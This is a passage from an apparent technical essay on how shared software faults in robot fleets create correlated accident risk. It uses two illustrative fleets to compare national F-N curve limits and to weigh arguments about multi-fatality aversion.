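The proof works because averaging over many agents brings the independent terms close to μ but leaves the shock unchanged, since the shock is the same for all of them. For Fleet B, M is 0.004 deaths per robot, p is 0.001 and μ is 0.000036. The worst 1% of years would then average 0.000436 deaths per robot, about 11 times the overall mean of 0.00004, no matter how many more robots the company added.

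Nagaraj and Lee describe their paper as preliminary and their numbers as illustrative, and they say estimating real values is the central open problem. The mathematics is well established. They point out that models of loan portfolios have the same structure, because a bank can spread its risk over many borrowers but a recession hits them all. Insurers have a similar worry about software agents, because more than 80% of deployments depend on three model providers, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026).

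The theorem applies to a robot fleet if the shock grows with the fleet. It fits faulty updates well, because they can reach every new robot, but it does not fit a blackout in one city. If a company expands from one city to ten, blackouts can happen in ten places, but each affects only a tenth of its robots, so the worst year shrinks relative to the average. The ratio of worst year to average would not shrink if the company instead put ten times as many robots in the same city.

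Robots can also make each other's failures worse, as when Waymo's cars blocked one another during the San Francisco blackout. Nagaraj and Lee model this by adding to each agent's harm a fraction λ of the average harm the other agents cause. The average harm then grows by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − λ), so a λ of 0.5 doubles it. A constant λ does not create a common shock in a very large fleet, because independent failures still average out and λ only scales that average. But if agents respond to each other more strongly in bad conditions, their harms can rise together even when no two of them share a model.

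### Uncertainty about a rate that every copy shares

The calculations so far take the rate of 10⁻⁸ as known, but nobody knows the true rate of a new policy. Suppose its developers are 99% sure that testing found all the serious flaws, in which case the robots cause 5 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour. There is a 1% chance that testing missed one, and then the rate is 100 times as high, 5 × 10⁻⁷. The mean is still about 10⁻⁸:

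0.99 × 5 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 5 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 10⁻⁸.

A fleet of 10,000 robots would kill 0.2 people a year in the likely case and 20 in the unlikely case, which has a 1% chance of being true. The unlikely case therefore contributes 0.2 expected deaths a year, about half of the total.

The fleet in this example has about a 1% chance of ten or more deaths in its first year, ten times Fleet B's chance, even though nothing in the example resembles a common shock. Every accident kills one person, and the accidents are independent once the true rate is fixed. But the robots are copies of one policy with the same parameters, so either all of them have a serious flaw or none do. If each robot instead had its own 1% chance of a serious flaw, about 100 of the 10,000 would be bad, and there would be little doubt that the fleet would kill close to 0.4 people a year on average.

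George Apostolakis and Stan Kaplan described this trap in a 1981 paper on pitfalls in risk calculations for nuclear plants. Suppose two identical pumps each fail on about 1% of occasions, and this average is made up in the same way as the robots' rate: there is a 99% chance that the pumps are good and fail 0.5% of the time, and a 1% chance that they are bad and fail half the time. Because the pumps are identical, either both are good or both are bad, so the chance that both fail on the same occasion is 0.99 × 0.005² + 0.01 × 0.5², or about 1 in 400. An analyst who treats their failure rates as separate unknowns will multiply 1% by 1% and get 1 in 10,000, which is too low by a factor of about 25.

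Nuclear risk analysts now call this state-of-knowledge correlation, and EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry, has published guidance on how to handle it. Wilson and Hunt (2000) argue that the usual treatment exaggerates the danger, and that assuming uncorrelated data gives a more realistic but still conservative answer. Their objection has some force for pumps, because two pumps from the same factory differ in wear and maintenance, and analysts who estimate both failure rates from one set of records may be treating the pumps as more alike than they are. The objection is weaker for a learned policy, whose copies have identical parameters. Robots work in different surroundings, so their failure rates will differ somewhat, but a serious flaw in the policy would probably raise most of them together.

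A bad shared rate would at least show up quickly in a large fleet. At 20 deaths a year, someone would die about every 18 days. Suppose the chance that the rate is this high starts at 1 in 100. Three months without a death would reduce that chance to about 1 in 14,000, while two deaths in the first month would instead raise it to about 95%. The company would not have to wait years to detect the problem, but it would still have to report the deaths and act on them.

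### What operating experience can reveal

A common shock is not preceded by a run of early deaths. A fleet that has gone 12 years without such a shock may be immune, or it may have one every 1,000 years on average.

Statisticians often ask for 95% confidence that a rate is below some limit. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that, when testers have seen no failures, this means a failure-free record would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring if the true rate were above the limit. For a shock that comes once in 1,000 years, the chance of none in T years is e^(−T/1,000), which falls to 5% when T is about 3,000. In general, the failure-free record needed is about 3 divided by the rate. The same rule gives a well-known RAND Corporation estimate, cited by Zhao and colleagues, that driverless cars would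 need 275 million miles without a fatality to show they are as safe as American drivers, who had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013.

A large fleet makes it much easier to demonstrate a low average rate. A limit of 10⁻⁸ deaths per robot-hour requires 300 million hours without a death. Ten thousand robots would take seven and a half years to work that long, and 100,000 would take nine months. (A fleet whose true rate is exactly 10⁻⁸ has only a 5% chance of getting through those hours without a death, so in practice it would have to be a good deal safer than the limit to pass.)

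A larger fleet does not help rule out a shock that hits every robot at once. Running 10,000 robots on one update channel for a year provides only one year of data on how often that channel fails. Ruling out Fleet B's shock takes 3,000 event-free years whether the fleet has a thousand robots or a million.

Evidence other than road tests can shorten the wait. Zhao and colleagues use a cautious form of Bayesian inference, which combines earlier beliefs with new data. The assessor states only how confident she is that the design goal has been met, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic beliefs consistent with that statement. If she is 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, 69 million fatality-free miles are enough. If she is only 10% confident, the requirement rises to 476 million. The same formula can be applied to Fleet B. An engineer who is initially 10%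 sure that shocks come no more than once in 100,000 years would need about 5,200 event-free years to be 95% sure that they come less than once in 1,000 years. Initial confidence of 90% reduces this to about 750 years, which is still longer than any company can wait.

The nuclear industry has the same shortage of data and deals with it by pooling. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*, by Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, explains that common-mode failures are so rare that countries have to combine their operating experience to learn about them. With roughly 400 power reactors in the world, 3,000 reactor-years accumulate in seven or eight years. Robot developers could pool their records too, but there are far fewer fleets than reactors, so ten developers with comparable systems would need 300 years to accumulate as many fleet-years.

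Years may also be the wrong unit. If the danger comes from updates, each update is a trial. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 updates causes a disaster, a company would need 3,000 harmless updates, or about 58 years of weekly releases. Even this assumes that the chance of disaster stays the same from one release to the next. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) warns that software changes and new surroundings can undermine the assumptions of a constant rate and independent events, although models that rely on them may still be useful approximations.

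A larger fleet does help when one robot meets the triggering situation before the others. If a single robot would encounter a particular street scene once in 10,000 years of work, a fleet of 100 would probably encounter it about once a century, and a fleet of 10,000 about once a year. The same 2025 paper cites Edward Adams's study of large IBM software systems, in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which caused a failure once in 5,000 years of normal operation. In a fleet of 10,000, such a bug would cause a failure once or twice a year. The first robot to fail may hurt someone, but the company then has a chance to repair the other 9,999. Waymo's flood recall followed this pattern.

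An early encounter with a situation helps the rest of the fleet only if the robots do not all meet it at the same time. A lost server connection or a faulty update sent to every robot affects them all at once, so none can benefit from another's earlier failure. Snow is an intermediate case, because few robots see it in October but thousands may see it on one morning in December. A smaller fleet would take longer to discover its rare flaws but would have fewer robots exposed to them, which is one argument for expanding a fleet only as evidence about it accumulates.

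Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, notes that a car can have a low average accident rate because it drives mostly in easy conditions. He proposes pooling records from all cars of one type to estimate the chance of an accident in each kind of condition, then using each car's driving history to calculate its individual risk. In his examples, pooling reduces the uncertainty much faster than a single car's data could. The examples are artificial because the accident databases he examined lacked the necessary detail, and his method assumes that a failure in one mile does not affect the next. The method would help identify a driving policy that performs badly on wet roads, but it would not show how many cars might fail in the same storm.

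To learn that, investigators need to know which failures happened together and why. A database that lists the car, date and damage for each crash may be enough to calculate a rate per mile. To calculate a beta factor, investigators also need a record of the links between crashes, such as two crashes involving the same tow truck.

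## Frequency-number curves and the limits regulators draw on them

A frequency-number (F-N) curve plots the yearly frequency, F(N), of accidents that kill N or more people against N. Regulators can limit large accidents by drawing a line on the same graph and asking operators to keep the curve below it. These lines differ so much between countries that the same fleet can pass in one and fail badly in another.

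### From a list of accidents to a curve

Risk analysts begin with a list of the accidents that could happen. For each one, they estimate how often it would occur and how many people it would kill, which may depend on the wind, the time of day and who is nearby. O'Donnell (2009), in *Recent developments in the use of societal risk assessment*, a paper from Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), writes a small f for the frequency of one such accident and a capital F for the cumulative frequency of accidents with N or more deaths. An invented chemical site, whose accidents would kill only people in the neighbouring streets, might have this list:

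| Accident | Deaths | Frequency per year (f) | Frequency of this many deaths or more (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gas leak | 1 | 0.005 | 0.00722 |
| Tank fire | 3 | 0.002 | 0.00222 |
| Gas cloud by day | 20 | 0.0002 | 0.00022 |
| Gas cloud by night | 200 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |

An analyst fills in the last column by keeping a running total of the frequencies, starting with the largest accident at the bottom of the table and working up. The curve is flat between the listed accident sizes. For example, F(100) equals F(200), because the night-time cloud is the only accident that would kill 100 people or more.

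Multiplying each accident's deaths by its frequency gives the site's expected deaths: 0.005 + 0.006 + 0.004 + 0.004 = 0.019 a year. The curve contains the same number. An accident with three deaths counts once in F(1), once in F(2) and once in F(3), so it counts once for each person it kills. Adding up the whole curve therefore gives the expected deaths:

F(1) + F(2) + F(3) + … = 1 × f(1) + 2 × f(2) + 3 × f(3) + …

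where f(n) is the total frequency of accidents with exactly n deaths. For the chemical site, the left-hand side is 0.00722 + 2 × 0.00222 + 17 × 0.00022 + 180 × 0.00002, which is again 0.019. O'Donnell calls this sum, which is all that a rate target limits, the expectation value or potential loss of life.

Fleet A and Fleet B have the same sum but very different curves.

| Deaths in one accident (N) | F(N) for Fleet A | F(N) for Fleet B |
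|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.361 |
| 2 to 40 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 41 or more | 0 | 0 |
| Sum over all N | 0.4 | 0.361 + 39 × 0.001 = 0.4 |

Fleet A's curve is a single point at N = 1. Fleet B's starts slightly lower, drops to 0.001 at N = 2 and stays there until it ends at N = 40. Analysts usually plot both axes on logarithmic scales, where each step multiplies the value by ten, because rare accidents would otherwise be too close to zero to see. On such a plot, the two fleets look almost identical at N = 1, but Fleet B has an obvious long tail.

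The curve counts accidents by the number of people each one kills, so it doesn't add up deaths from separate accidents in the same year. Fleet A has two or more deaths in about 6% of years, but its F(2) is zero because those people die in separate accidents. The curve's accuracy therefore depends on whether the analyst groups deaths into accidents correctly. If an analyst wrongly counted Fleet B's shock as 40 separate accidents, F(1) would be 0.4 and F would be zero for any larger number of deaths, which is Fleet A's curve.

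### Reactors and Canvey Island

Judging accidents by both size and frequency began in the nuclear industry. In 1967 the British engineer F. R. Farmer plotted possible reactor accidents by how often they would happen and how much radioactive iodine they would release. He proposed a boundary line that permitted a large release only if it was much rarer than a small one. The American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, known as WASH-1400, put deaths on the horizontal axis instead. It compared 100 reactors with hazards such as air crashes, dam failures and meteorites, and estimated that the reactors were far safer than most of them. A review panel later concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates.

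British regulators adopted the method for oil and chemicals at Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, where thousands of people lived near refineries and storage tanks. The investigation arose from a proposal to withdraw planning permission for another refinery, according to GlobalSpec's *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*. HSE published reports on it in 1978 and 1981. Much of Britain's later policy on accidents that kill several people stems from ministers' decisions about Canvey Island.

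### What the slope of a limit means

A criterion line is usually a formula of the form

F = C ÷ N^α.

C is the permitted frequency at N = 1, and α determines how quickly the limit falls as accidents get larger. On logarithmic axes, the formula gives a straight line with a slope of −α. An activity meets the criterion if its curve stays on or below the line.

Suppose a regulator tolerates an accident with ten deaths once in 1,000 years. If α, the steepness of the limit line, is 1, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times as rare, so the limit for 100 deaths is once in 10,000 years. If α is 2, it must be 100 times as rare, or once in 100,000 years. *Safety Standards*, a chapter in TU Delft's online textbook, calls a line with α = 1 risk neutral and a line with α = 2 risk averse. People disagree about whether the steeper slope is justified.

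The slope, α, determines how a regulator would rank the three fleets with equal averages and beta factors. The first fleet's shock kills 4 people every 100 years, Fleet B's kills 40 every 1,000 years, and the third's kills 400 every 10,000 years. N × F is 0.04 for each, so the three shocks are equally bad under a line with α = 1. With α = 2, the comparison uses N² × F, which is 0.16 for the smallest shock, 1.6 for Fleet B's and 16 for the largest, so the fleet with the rarest shock ranks worst.

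"Risk neutral" is a slightly misleading name for a limit line with α = 1, because a site breaks the limit if its curve rises above the line at any point, whatever its expected deaths. Take the line F = 0.01/N. A site whose curve follows it exactly from N = 1 to N = 1,000 complies, with about 0.075 expected deaths a year. Another site has only one possible accident, which would kill 100 people and has a frequency of 0.00012 a year. Its expected deaths are only 0.012 a year, but it breaks the limit, which is 0.0001 at N = 100. O'Donnell mentions a concern in the literature that F-N curves are poor tools for making decisions, but also describes them as the generally accepted best way to present societal risk.

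A line with α = 1 also sets no ceiling on the total if it continues indefinitely. The sum 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …) grows slowly but without limit, so the permitted total depends on the largest accident the regulator includes. With α = 2, the sum stays below about 1.64 × C. Some regulators add a cut-off, such as a number of deaths above which they accept no accident, however rare.

### The British limit

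The British criterion is officially a single point. In HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based this limit on the risk from the installations at Canvey Island, which ministers judged to be just tolerable after improvements. Parliament had also discussed the reports on those installations. The limit therefore comes from a political judgment about one place, not from weighing the benefits of industry against the harm from large accidents.

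HSE warns that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. The criterion covers one "major industrial activity" at a time, such as all the chemical plant a company controls within a site boundary, a cross-country pipeline, or a railway line carrying dangerous goods. A fleet of robots working in hospitals, warehouses and streets probably resembles a refinery even less than a dam does. HSE also says that F-N curves have drawbacks but have proved helpful "in the absence of much else".

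HSE's earlier *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992) describes a much looser limit, also based on Canvey Island. An advisory committee used the second Canvey report to judge the transport of dangerous substances. The committee's limit was 500 deaths at a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year, which allowed accidents ten times as large at the same frequency. The committee extended this point into a line with α = 1, F = 0.1/N, which gives no extra weight to large accidents. It applied the line to individual ports and to major road and rail routes.

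The committee also checked whether each port was dangerous for the amount of work it did. It divided the risk at Canvey by the tonnes of dangerous substances handled there, then multiplied the result by the tonnage at each other port to get a "scrutiny level". A port whose risk came close to this level deserved a closer look, even if the risk was still tolerable. The committee calculated a similar level for Britain as a whole, but it could not decide what national level would be intolerable. Setting a limit for a worldwide robot fleet will involve a similar difficulty.

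One point does not determine a line, as Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, point out. The usual extension comes from HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which advised inspectors of sites with large stocks of dangerous substances. It assumes a slope of −1 through the 2001 point, which gives

F = 0.01 ÷ N.

HSE regards the risk as broadly acceptable below a second line, which is 100 times lower. Between the two lines, operators should reduce the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. The chemical site in the first table lies just below the upper line at every N.

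HSE has since withdrawn the guidance, and even while it was in use, the line was less strict than the word "intolerable" suggests. The guidance called the region above the line "uncomfortably high", and HSE's policy was not to enforce risk reduction on purely societal grounds. O'Donnell reports that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major-hazard sites exceeded the 2001 point. That point remains official because HSE still presents *Reducing risks, protecting people*, on a web page updated in July 2024, as the approach its inspectors use to evaluate risks.

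The withdrawn guidance told inspectors to rely on expected deaths for quick assessments instead of an index that gave extra weight to large accidents, because research had questioned that weighting. It used the extended line to derive an upper limit of 75,000 for potential loss of life. The unit appears to be deaths per million years, because that would make the limit 0.075 deaths a year, which matches the sum of F = 0.01/N from N = 1 to N = 1,000. Fleet A and Fleet B are equally bad when measured by expected deaths, since each has 0.4 a year, a little over five times the limit.

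Companies adjust the target further when they assess one type of accident at a time. The line covers everything that could go wrong at a site, so a single scenario should not use up the whole allowance. Stanley and colleagues describe a common rule of thumb that divides the target by ten, as if the site had ten similar accident scenarios. For a robot fleet, any allowance would likewise have to cover network failures, blind spots and security breaches as well as faulty updates.

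HSE handles new buildings near existing sites differently, because refusing permission for a house costs much less than rebuilding a refinery. It relies mainly on individual risk. For most housing, it advises against a significant development where the yearly risk to a hypothetical resident is above 10 in a million, and does not object on safety grounds where the risk is below 1 in a million. Individual risk alone would understate the danger at a supermarket, where each shopper stays only briefly and so faces little risk, but an accident at a busy time could kill many people. HSE therefore treated a shop with 100 people at peak periods as equivalent to ten houses. Robots in railway stations or shopping centres would pose a similar problem, because each passer-by spends only a few seconds near them.

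### The Dutch guide value and its replacement

For many years the Netherlands compared chemical installations with a much stricter line,

F = 0.001 ÷ N²,

for accidents with ten or more deaths. It allowed such accidents once in 100,000 years, and accidents with 100 or more deaths only once in ten million years. The invented chemical site, which passes the extended British limit, would be 800 times over this one at N = 200.

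TU Delft gives a formula that connects the Dutch line with a limit for the whole country. Advisers on Dutch flood defences had proposed that the yearly deaths from an activity should satisfy

E + k × σ ≤ 100 × β.

Here E is the expected number of deaths in the country, σ is the standard deviation and k is 3. The number β is small for risks that people do not choose and that bring them little benefit. Suppose the country has 1,000 sites, and each has a probability p of an accident that kills n people. If the accidents are independent, the variances add up to about 1,000 × p × n². For rare, large accidents, E is small enough to ignore, so the condition becomes

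3 × √(1,000 × p) × n ≤ 100 × β.

With β = 0.03, this gives p ≤ 0.001 ÷ n², which is the Dutch line. The limit contains n² because the variance depends on the square of the number of deaths.

This calculation assumes that the sites are independent. If one shared fault could cause the accident at all 1,000 sites at once, the standard deviation would be about 1,000 × n × √p, and the same national limit would require p to be 1,000 times smaller. A regulator who applied the Dutch line to 1,000 warehouses whose robots run one policy would therefore be assuming that the warehouses fail independently, which might not be true.

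*Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a briefing for local officials from Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving, calls the line a guide value and says municipalities had some freedom in how they dealt with it. The line was never a hard legal limit, but an authority that let a site exceed it had to give reasons. According to TU Delft, the authority had to justify the risk even when the site stayed below the line. For roads, railways and pipelines, analysts drew a separate curve for each kilometre of route, so a pipeline did not exceed the line merely because it was long.

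On 1 January 2024, a new planning law replaced the comparison with attention areas, which are zones around a hazard where people indoors may not have enough protection. An evaluation had found that F-N curves did not match how officials and the public thought about risk, according to Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving. The government also wanted planners to discuss safety while they could still change a design, instead of checking a nearly finished plan against a curve. The 2020 briefing defined the zones by physical effects:

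| Type of attention area | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| Fire | Heat from a burning pool or jet may exceed 10 kW per square metre |
| Explosion | Blast pressure may exceed 10 kPa, or heat from an exploding gas tank may exceed 35 kW per square metre |
| Toxic cloud | People indoors may die within 30 minutes, up to 1.5 km from the source |

Frequency still plays some part in these zones. Under the 2020 plans, the boundary was the greatest distance at which an accident could kill people indoors, counting only accidents expected more than once in a billion years. Officials were still discussing whether to change this cut-off to once in 100 million years. An accident just above the cut-off affects the map as much as it would if it were 1,000 times as frequent.

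Stibbe's *External safety under the Environment and Planning Act*, a law firm's guide to the change, explains that Dutch municipalities must still take account of group risk, the yearly probability that an accident kills ten or more people. There is no standard value for how much group risk is too much. The simplest way to comply is to keep vulnerable buildings out of the attention area, and a municipality that allows them there must ensure that protective measures are in place. The separate limit on individual risk, 1 in a million a year for homes and similar buildings, is still in force.

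An attention area is easy to draw around a storage tank because heat and gas spread outwards from it. It would help little with a shared software fault, which could injure people near robots in many cities at once. The older method of counting deaths, which attention areas replaced, may suit that kind of accident better.

### How far limits differ

Hong Kong uses a line with α = 1, ten times lower than the extended British one, and a cut-off at 1,000 deaths. According to TU Delft, authorities have also drawn F-N lines for other hazards, including dams in the United States and Canada. The table compares the upper limits for several sizes of accident, in events per year.

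| Upper limit | Formula | 10 or more deaths | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canvey line in HSE's 1992 document | 0.1/N | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ |
| British point of 2001, extended | 0.01/N | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hong Kong | 0.001/N | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Former Dutch guide value | 0.001/N² | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ |

The Dutch limit, the strictest of these, is 1,000 times lower than the loosest for ten deaths. The gap grows to 100,000 times for 1,000 deaths because the Dutch line is steeper.

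*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey by Sandia National Laboratories, an American research centre, that found a similar spread. The acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ a year. The loosest value comes from British rules for transporting dangerous substances, which treat 10⁻⁴ as unacceptable and 10⁻⁶ as acceptable. (HSE's 1992 account of the same study implies a lower negligible level, 10⁻⁷.) The strictest comes from Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels, which treat 10⁻⁹ as unacceptable and 10⁻¹¹ as acceptable.

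Part of the spread may reflect regulators measuring different things. A limit for a major transport route covers far more activity than a limit for one tunnel, so it can reasonably be looser, but this is unlikely to explain a factor of 100,000. Koessler and colleagues conclude that most regulators seem to have adopted thresholds from other industries or countries, and that few have systematically compared costs and benefits. They report that the Dutch nuclear limit is 10⁻⁵/N² for 10 × N deaths, which is the same line as the guide value for chemical sites.

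HSE proposed that the emergency refuge on an offshore oil platform should fail less than once in 1,000 years. If the failure killed all 100 people on a typical platform, this limit would lie exactly on the 1992 Canvey line. HSE had proposed the figure for the refuge alone, so the match does little to confirm the line. It marked the point on its graph but warned readers not to take the match as a sign of more sophisticated reasoning.

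### The two fleets against the limits

None of these regulators had robots in mind, but comparing Fleet A and Fleet B with their lines shows how much the result depends on which line is used. The table gives each fleet's frequency as a multiple of the limit.

| Limit | Fleet A at N = 1 | Fleet B at N = 1 | Fleet B at N = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canvey line of 1992 | 4 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| British point of 2001, extended | 40 | 36 | 4 |
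| Hong Kong | 400 | 361 | 40 |
| Former Dutch guide value | no limit | no limit | 1,600 |

On the extended British line, both fleets fail badly at N = 1, where the limit is one fatal accident in 100 years. Fleet B passes from N = 2 to N = 10 but fails again from N = 11 to N = 40, and at N = 40 its frequency is four times the limit. The single deaths therefore exceed the limit by more than the shock does. This result reflects the comparison more than the fleets, because the comparison applies a limit meant for one industrial site to 10,000 robots in many places. The result would also change depending on which accidents are counted.

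The extension to N = 1 is also an assumption. HSE's criterion covers only accidents with 50 or more deaths. Fleet A never has such an accident, and neither does Fleet B if its shock always kills exactly 40 people. If the toll varies around 40, as it would if each robot had a 0.4% chance of killing someone during a shock, about 7% of shocks would kill 50 or more. Such accidents would then happen about 7 × 10⁻⁵ times a year, roughly a third of the limit. Both fleets therefore meet the British criterion as HSE wrote it.

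Fleet A passes the Dutch line because none of its accidents kills ten people. It would pass however many single deaths it caused, so this line cannot replace a limit on the average. Fleet B's shock frequency is 100 times the limit at N = 10 and 1,600 times the limit at N = 40. To comply, its shock could occur no more than once in 1.6 million years, compared with once in 4,000 years under the extended British line at N = 40.

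A developer could also make the shock smaller. If the shock still happened once in 1,000 years but killed nine people instead of 40, Fleet B would fall below the extended British line everywhere except at N = 1, and the Dutch line would no longer apply. The two lines therefore lead to almost the same advice for this fleet, even though they are very different.

The national formula behind the Dutch line separates the fleets less sharply. Expected deaths plus three standard deviations come to 2.3 for Fleet A and 4.6 for Fleet B. With β = 0.03, the limit is 3, so Fleet A passes and Fleet B fails. TU Delft suggests a β of 0.01 for factories, which both fleets would fail, and 0.1 for flooding, which both would pass. Someone would have to decide whether the risk from robots is more like the risk from factories or from flooding.

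If each fleet grows from 10,000 robots to 100,000, Fleet A has ten times as many accidents that each kill one person, so its curve moves up. If the death toll from Fleet B's shock grows in proportion to the fleet, the shock kills 400 people at the same frequency as before, so the tail of Fleet B's curve gets longer. At N = 400, Fleet B's frequency would be 40 times the extended British line and 160,000 times the Dutch one. Deaths per robot-hour would stay the same in both fleets, so a limit on that rate would not reflect the growth.

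These multiples depend on the invented frequency of one shock in 1,000 years. If the true frequency were one in 10,000 years, Fleet B would fall below the extended British line at N = 40 but would still be 160 times over the Dutch one. Engineers at chemical sites can estimate such frequencies from decades of records of leaking pipes and tanks, but even so, HSE told its inspectors to treat the results of its quick methods as a rough indication. Developers of learned policies have no comparable records for shared software faults. They could draw the left-hand end of a fleet's curve from its accident history, but for now they would mostly have to guess the tail.

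## Should one large accident count for more than many small ones?

A steep criterion line, such as the former Dutch one, reflects multi-fatality aversion, the view that one accident with N deaths is worse than N accidents with one death each. If that view is correct, Fleet B is worse than Fleet A, even though both have 0.4 expected deaths a year.

*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) reviews the research on this question and defines the question by comparing two distributions of deaths with the same average but different spreads. Someone who prefers the narrower distribution is "catastrophe averse", and someone who prefers the wider one is "catastrophe accepting". Fleet B has the wider distribution. A catastrophe in this sense can be small. The US President and Vice President avoid flying together because one crash could kill both, although taking separate planes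 makes it more likely that at least one of them dies.

### Why a large accident might be worse

A large accident can overwhelm rescue services and hospitals. Suppose a town's hospital can treat eight badly injured people at once and saves 90% of them, while those who have to wait have a 50% chance of surviving. If 40 separate accidents injure one person each, about four people die. If one accident injures all 40, about 17 die (0.8 of the eight treated immediately and 16 of the 32 who wait).

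These numbers are invented, but hospitals do have limited capacity. However, a good estimate of N already includes most of the harm from overloading them. An analyst who estimates the death toll properly will plot 17 deaths on the F-N curve, not four, so giving the 17 extra weight because the hospital was full would count the overload twice. Extra weight could still represent deaths the estimate leaves out, such as a heart patient across town who dies because every surgeon is busy.

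A large accident can also ruin a community. A village that loses 40 people may lose its school and its main employer, while 40 villages that lose one person each probably will not. The Health Council of the Netherlands' *Risk is more than just a number* (1996) notes that risk analyses often neglect indirect effects such as economic damage and lost jobs, although these can be the most important part of the risk.

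Grief can be a reason to prefer the risk of one large accident. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective. If each takes a different plane, one will die and the other three will mourn. If they all take the same plane, there is a 75% chance that everyone lives and a 25% chance that everyone dies. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, but Schelling thought society should encourage the family to fly together, because hardly anyone would be left bereaved.

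Another argument is that a large accident can be stronger evidence that a technology is dangerous. Suppose engineers say that a new kind of plant will have a major accident once in a million years, but outsiders think there is a 1% chance that the true figure is once in 100 years. If a plant has a major accident in its first five years, the outsiders should raise that 1% to about 99%. Everyone who lives near a similar plant then has reason to think their own risk is much higher than the engineers said. Small accidents usually reveal less, because they are common enough that one more changes little. But the strength of the evidence depends on how surprising the accident was, and an accident can be very surprising without killing many people.

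Some accidents could be so large that society might not recover. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths with the certainty of 200 deaths, which has the same expected toll. Sunstein would give priority to preventing the larger disaster, because losing about two-thirds of the US population would be more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. This is a persuasive reason not to judge risks of that scale by expected deaths alone, but it has little bearing on an accident that kills 40 people.

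### Counting every death equally

The opposing view is that a regulator should save as many lives as possible, because a victim loses just as much whether she dies alone or with 39 others. Standard cost-benefit analysis follows this view and multiplies expected deaths by a fixed sum of money per death. Rheinberger and Treich report a figure of about $8 million for the US Environmental Protection Agency. At 0.4 expected deaths a year, preventing all the deaths from either fleet would be worth 0.4 × $8 million = $3.2 million a year.

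Even if every death counts equally, a very small chance of disaster can be unacceptable. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, examined claims that a particle collider was safe because its chance of destroying the Earth was below 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years. With about six billion people alive, that limit allows up to 120 expected deaths. Kent argued that a limit consistent with the rules for radiation hazards would be about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, even without giving extra weight to large accidents or valuing the lives of future generations.

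To see what extra weight would mean for robots, one can multiply the frequency of each accident by N^a instead of N and add up the results:

score = Σ f(N) × N^a.

Here f(N) is the yearly frequency of accidents with exactly N deaths. When a is 1, the score is the expected number of deaths. When a is larger, accidents with many deaths count for more. Fleet A's score is 0.4 for any a, because each of its accidents kills one person. Fleet B's is 0.36 + 0.001 × 40^a.

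| Exponent a | One 40-death accident counts as | Fleet A's score | Fleet B's score | Fleet B relative to Fleet A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 single deaths | 0.4 | 0.40 | equal |
| 1.5 | 253 single deaths | 0.4 | 0.61 | 1.5 times worse |
| 2 | 1,600 single deaths | 0.4 | 1.96 | 4.9 times worse |
| 3 | 64,000 single deaths | 0.4 | 64.36 | 161 times worse |

With a = 2, each fleet's score equals its variance, so ranking the fleets by variance applies a strong form of multi-fatality aversion. On that ranking, Fleet B is as bad as a fleet that causes 1.96 single deaths a year. Over 1,000 years, that fleet would kill about 1,960 people and Fleet B about 400. It is hard to believe these outcomes are equally bad unless the 40-death accident does enormous damage besides killing 40 people.

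In his slides on risk limits, *F-N Criterion lines*, Høj expresses this damage in money, valuing one death at 7 million Swiss francs. With an exponent of 2, an accident with 100 deaths would have to cost 70 billion francs, of which the deaths account for only 700 million. An accident with 1,000 deaths would have to cost about 7 trillion, while the whole world produces less than 100 trillion a year. By the same arithmetic, Fleet B's shock would have to cause almost 11 billion francs of indirect damage. Høj recommends estimating the indirect consequences of large accidents directly instead of using an exponent to account for them.

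The exponent also affects how a company spends its safety budget. Suppose the company that runs Fleet B can afford either to eliminate the shock or to prevent 0.1 single-death accidents a year. Eliminating the shock would save an average of 0.04 lives a year, compared with 0.1 for the other measure. But with any exponent above about 1.25, eliminating the shock improves the score more. Over 1,000 years, choosing it would result in about 60 more deaths.

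### Spreading risk fairly can make large accidents likelier

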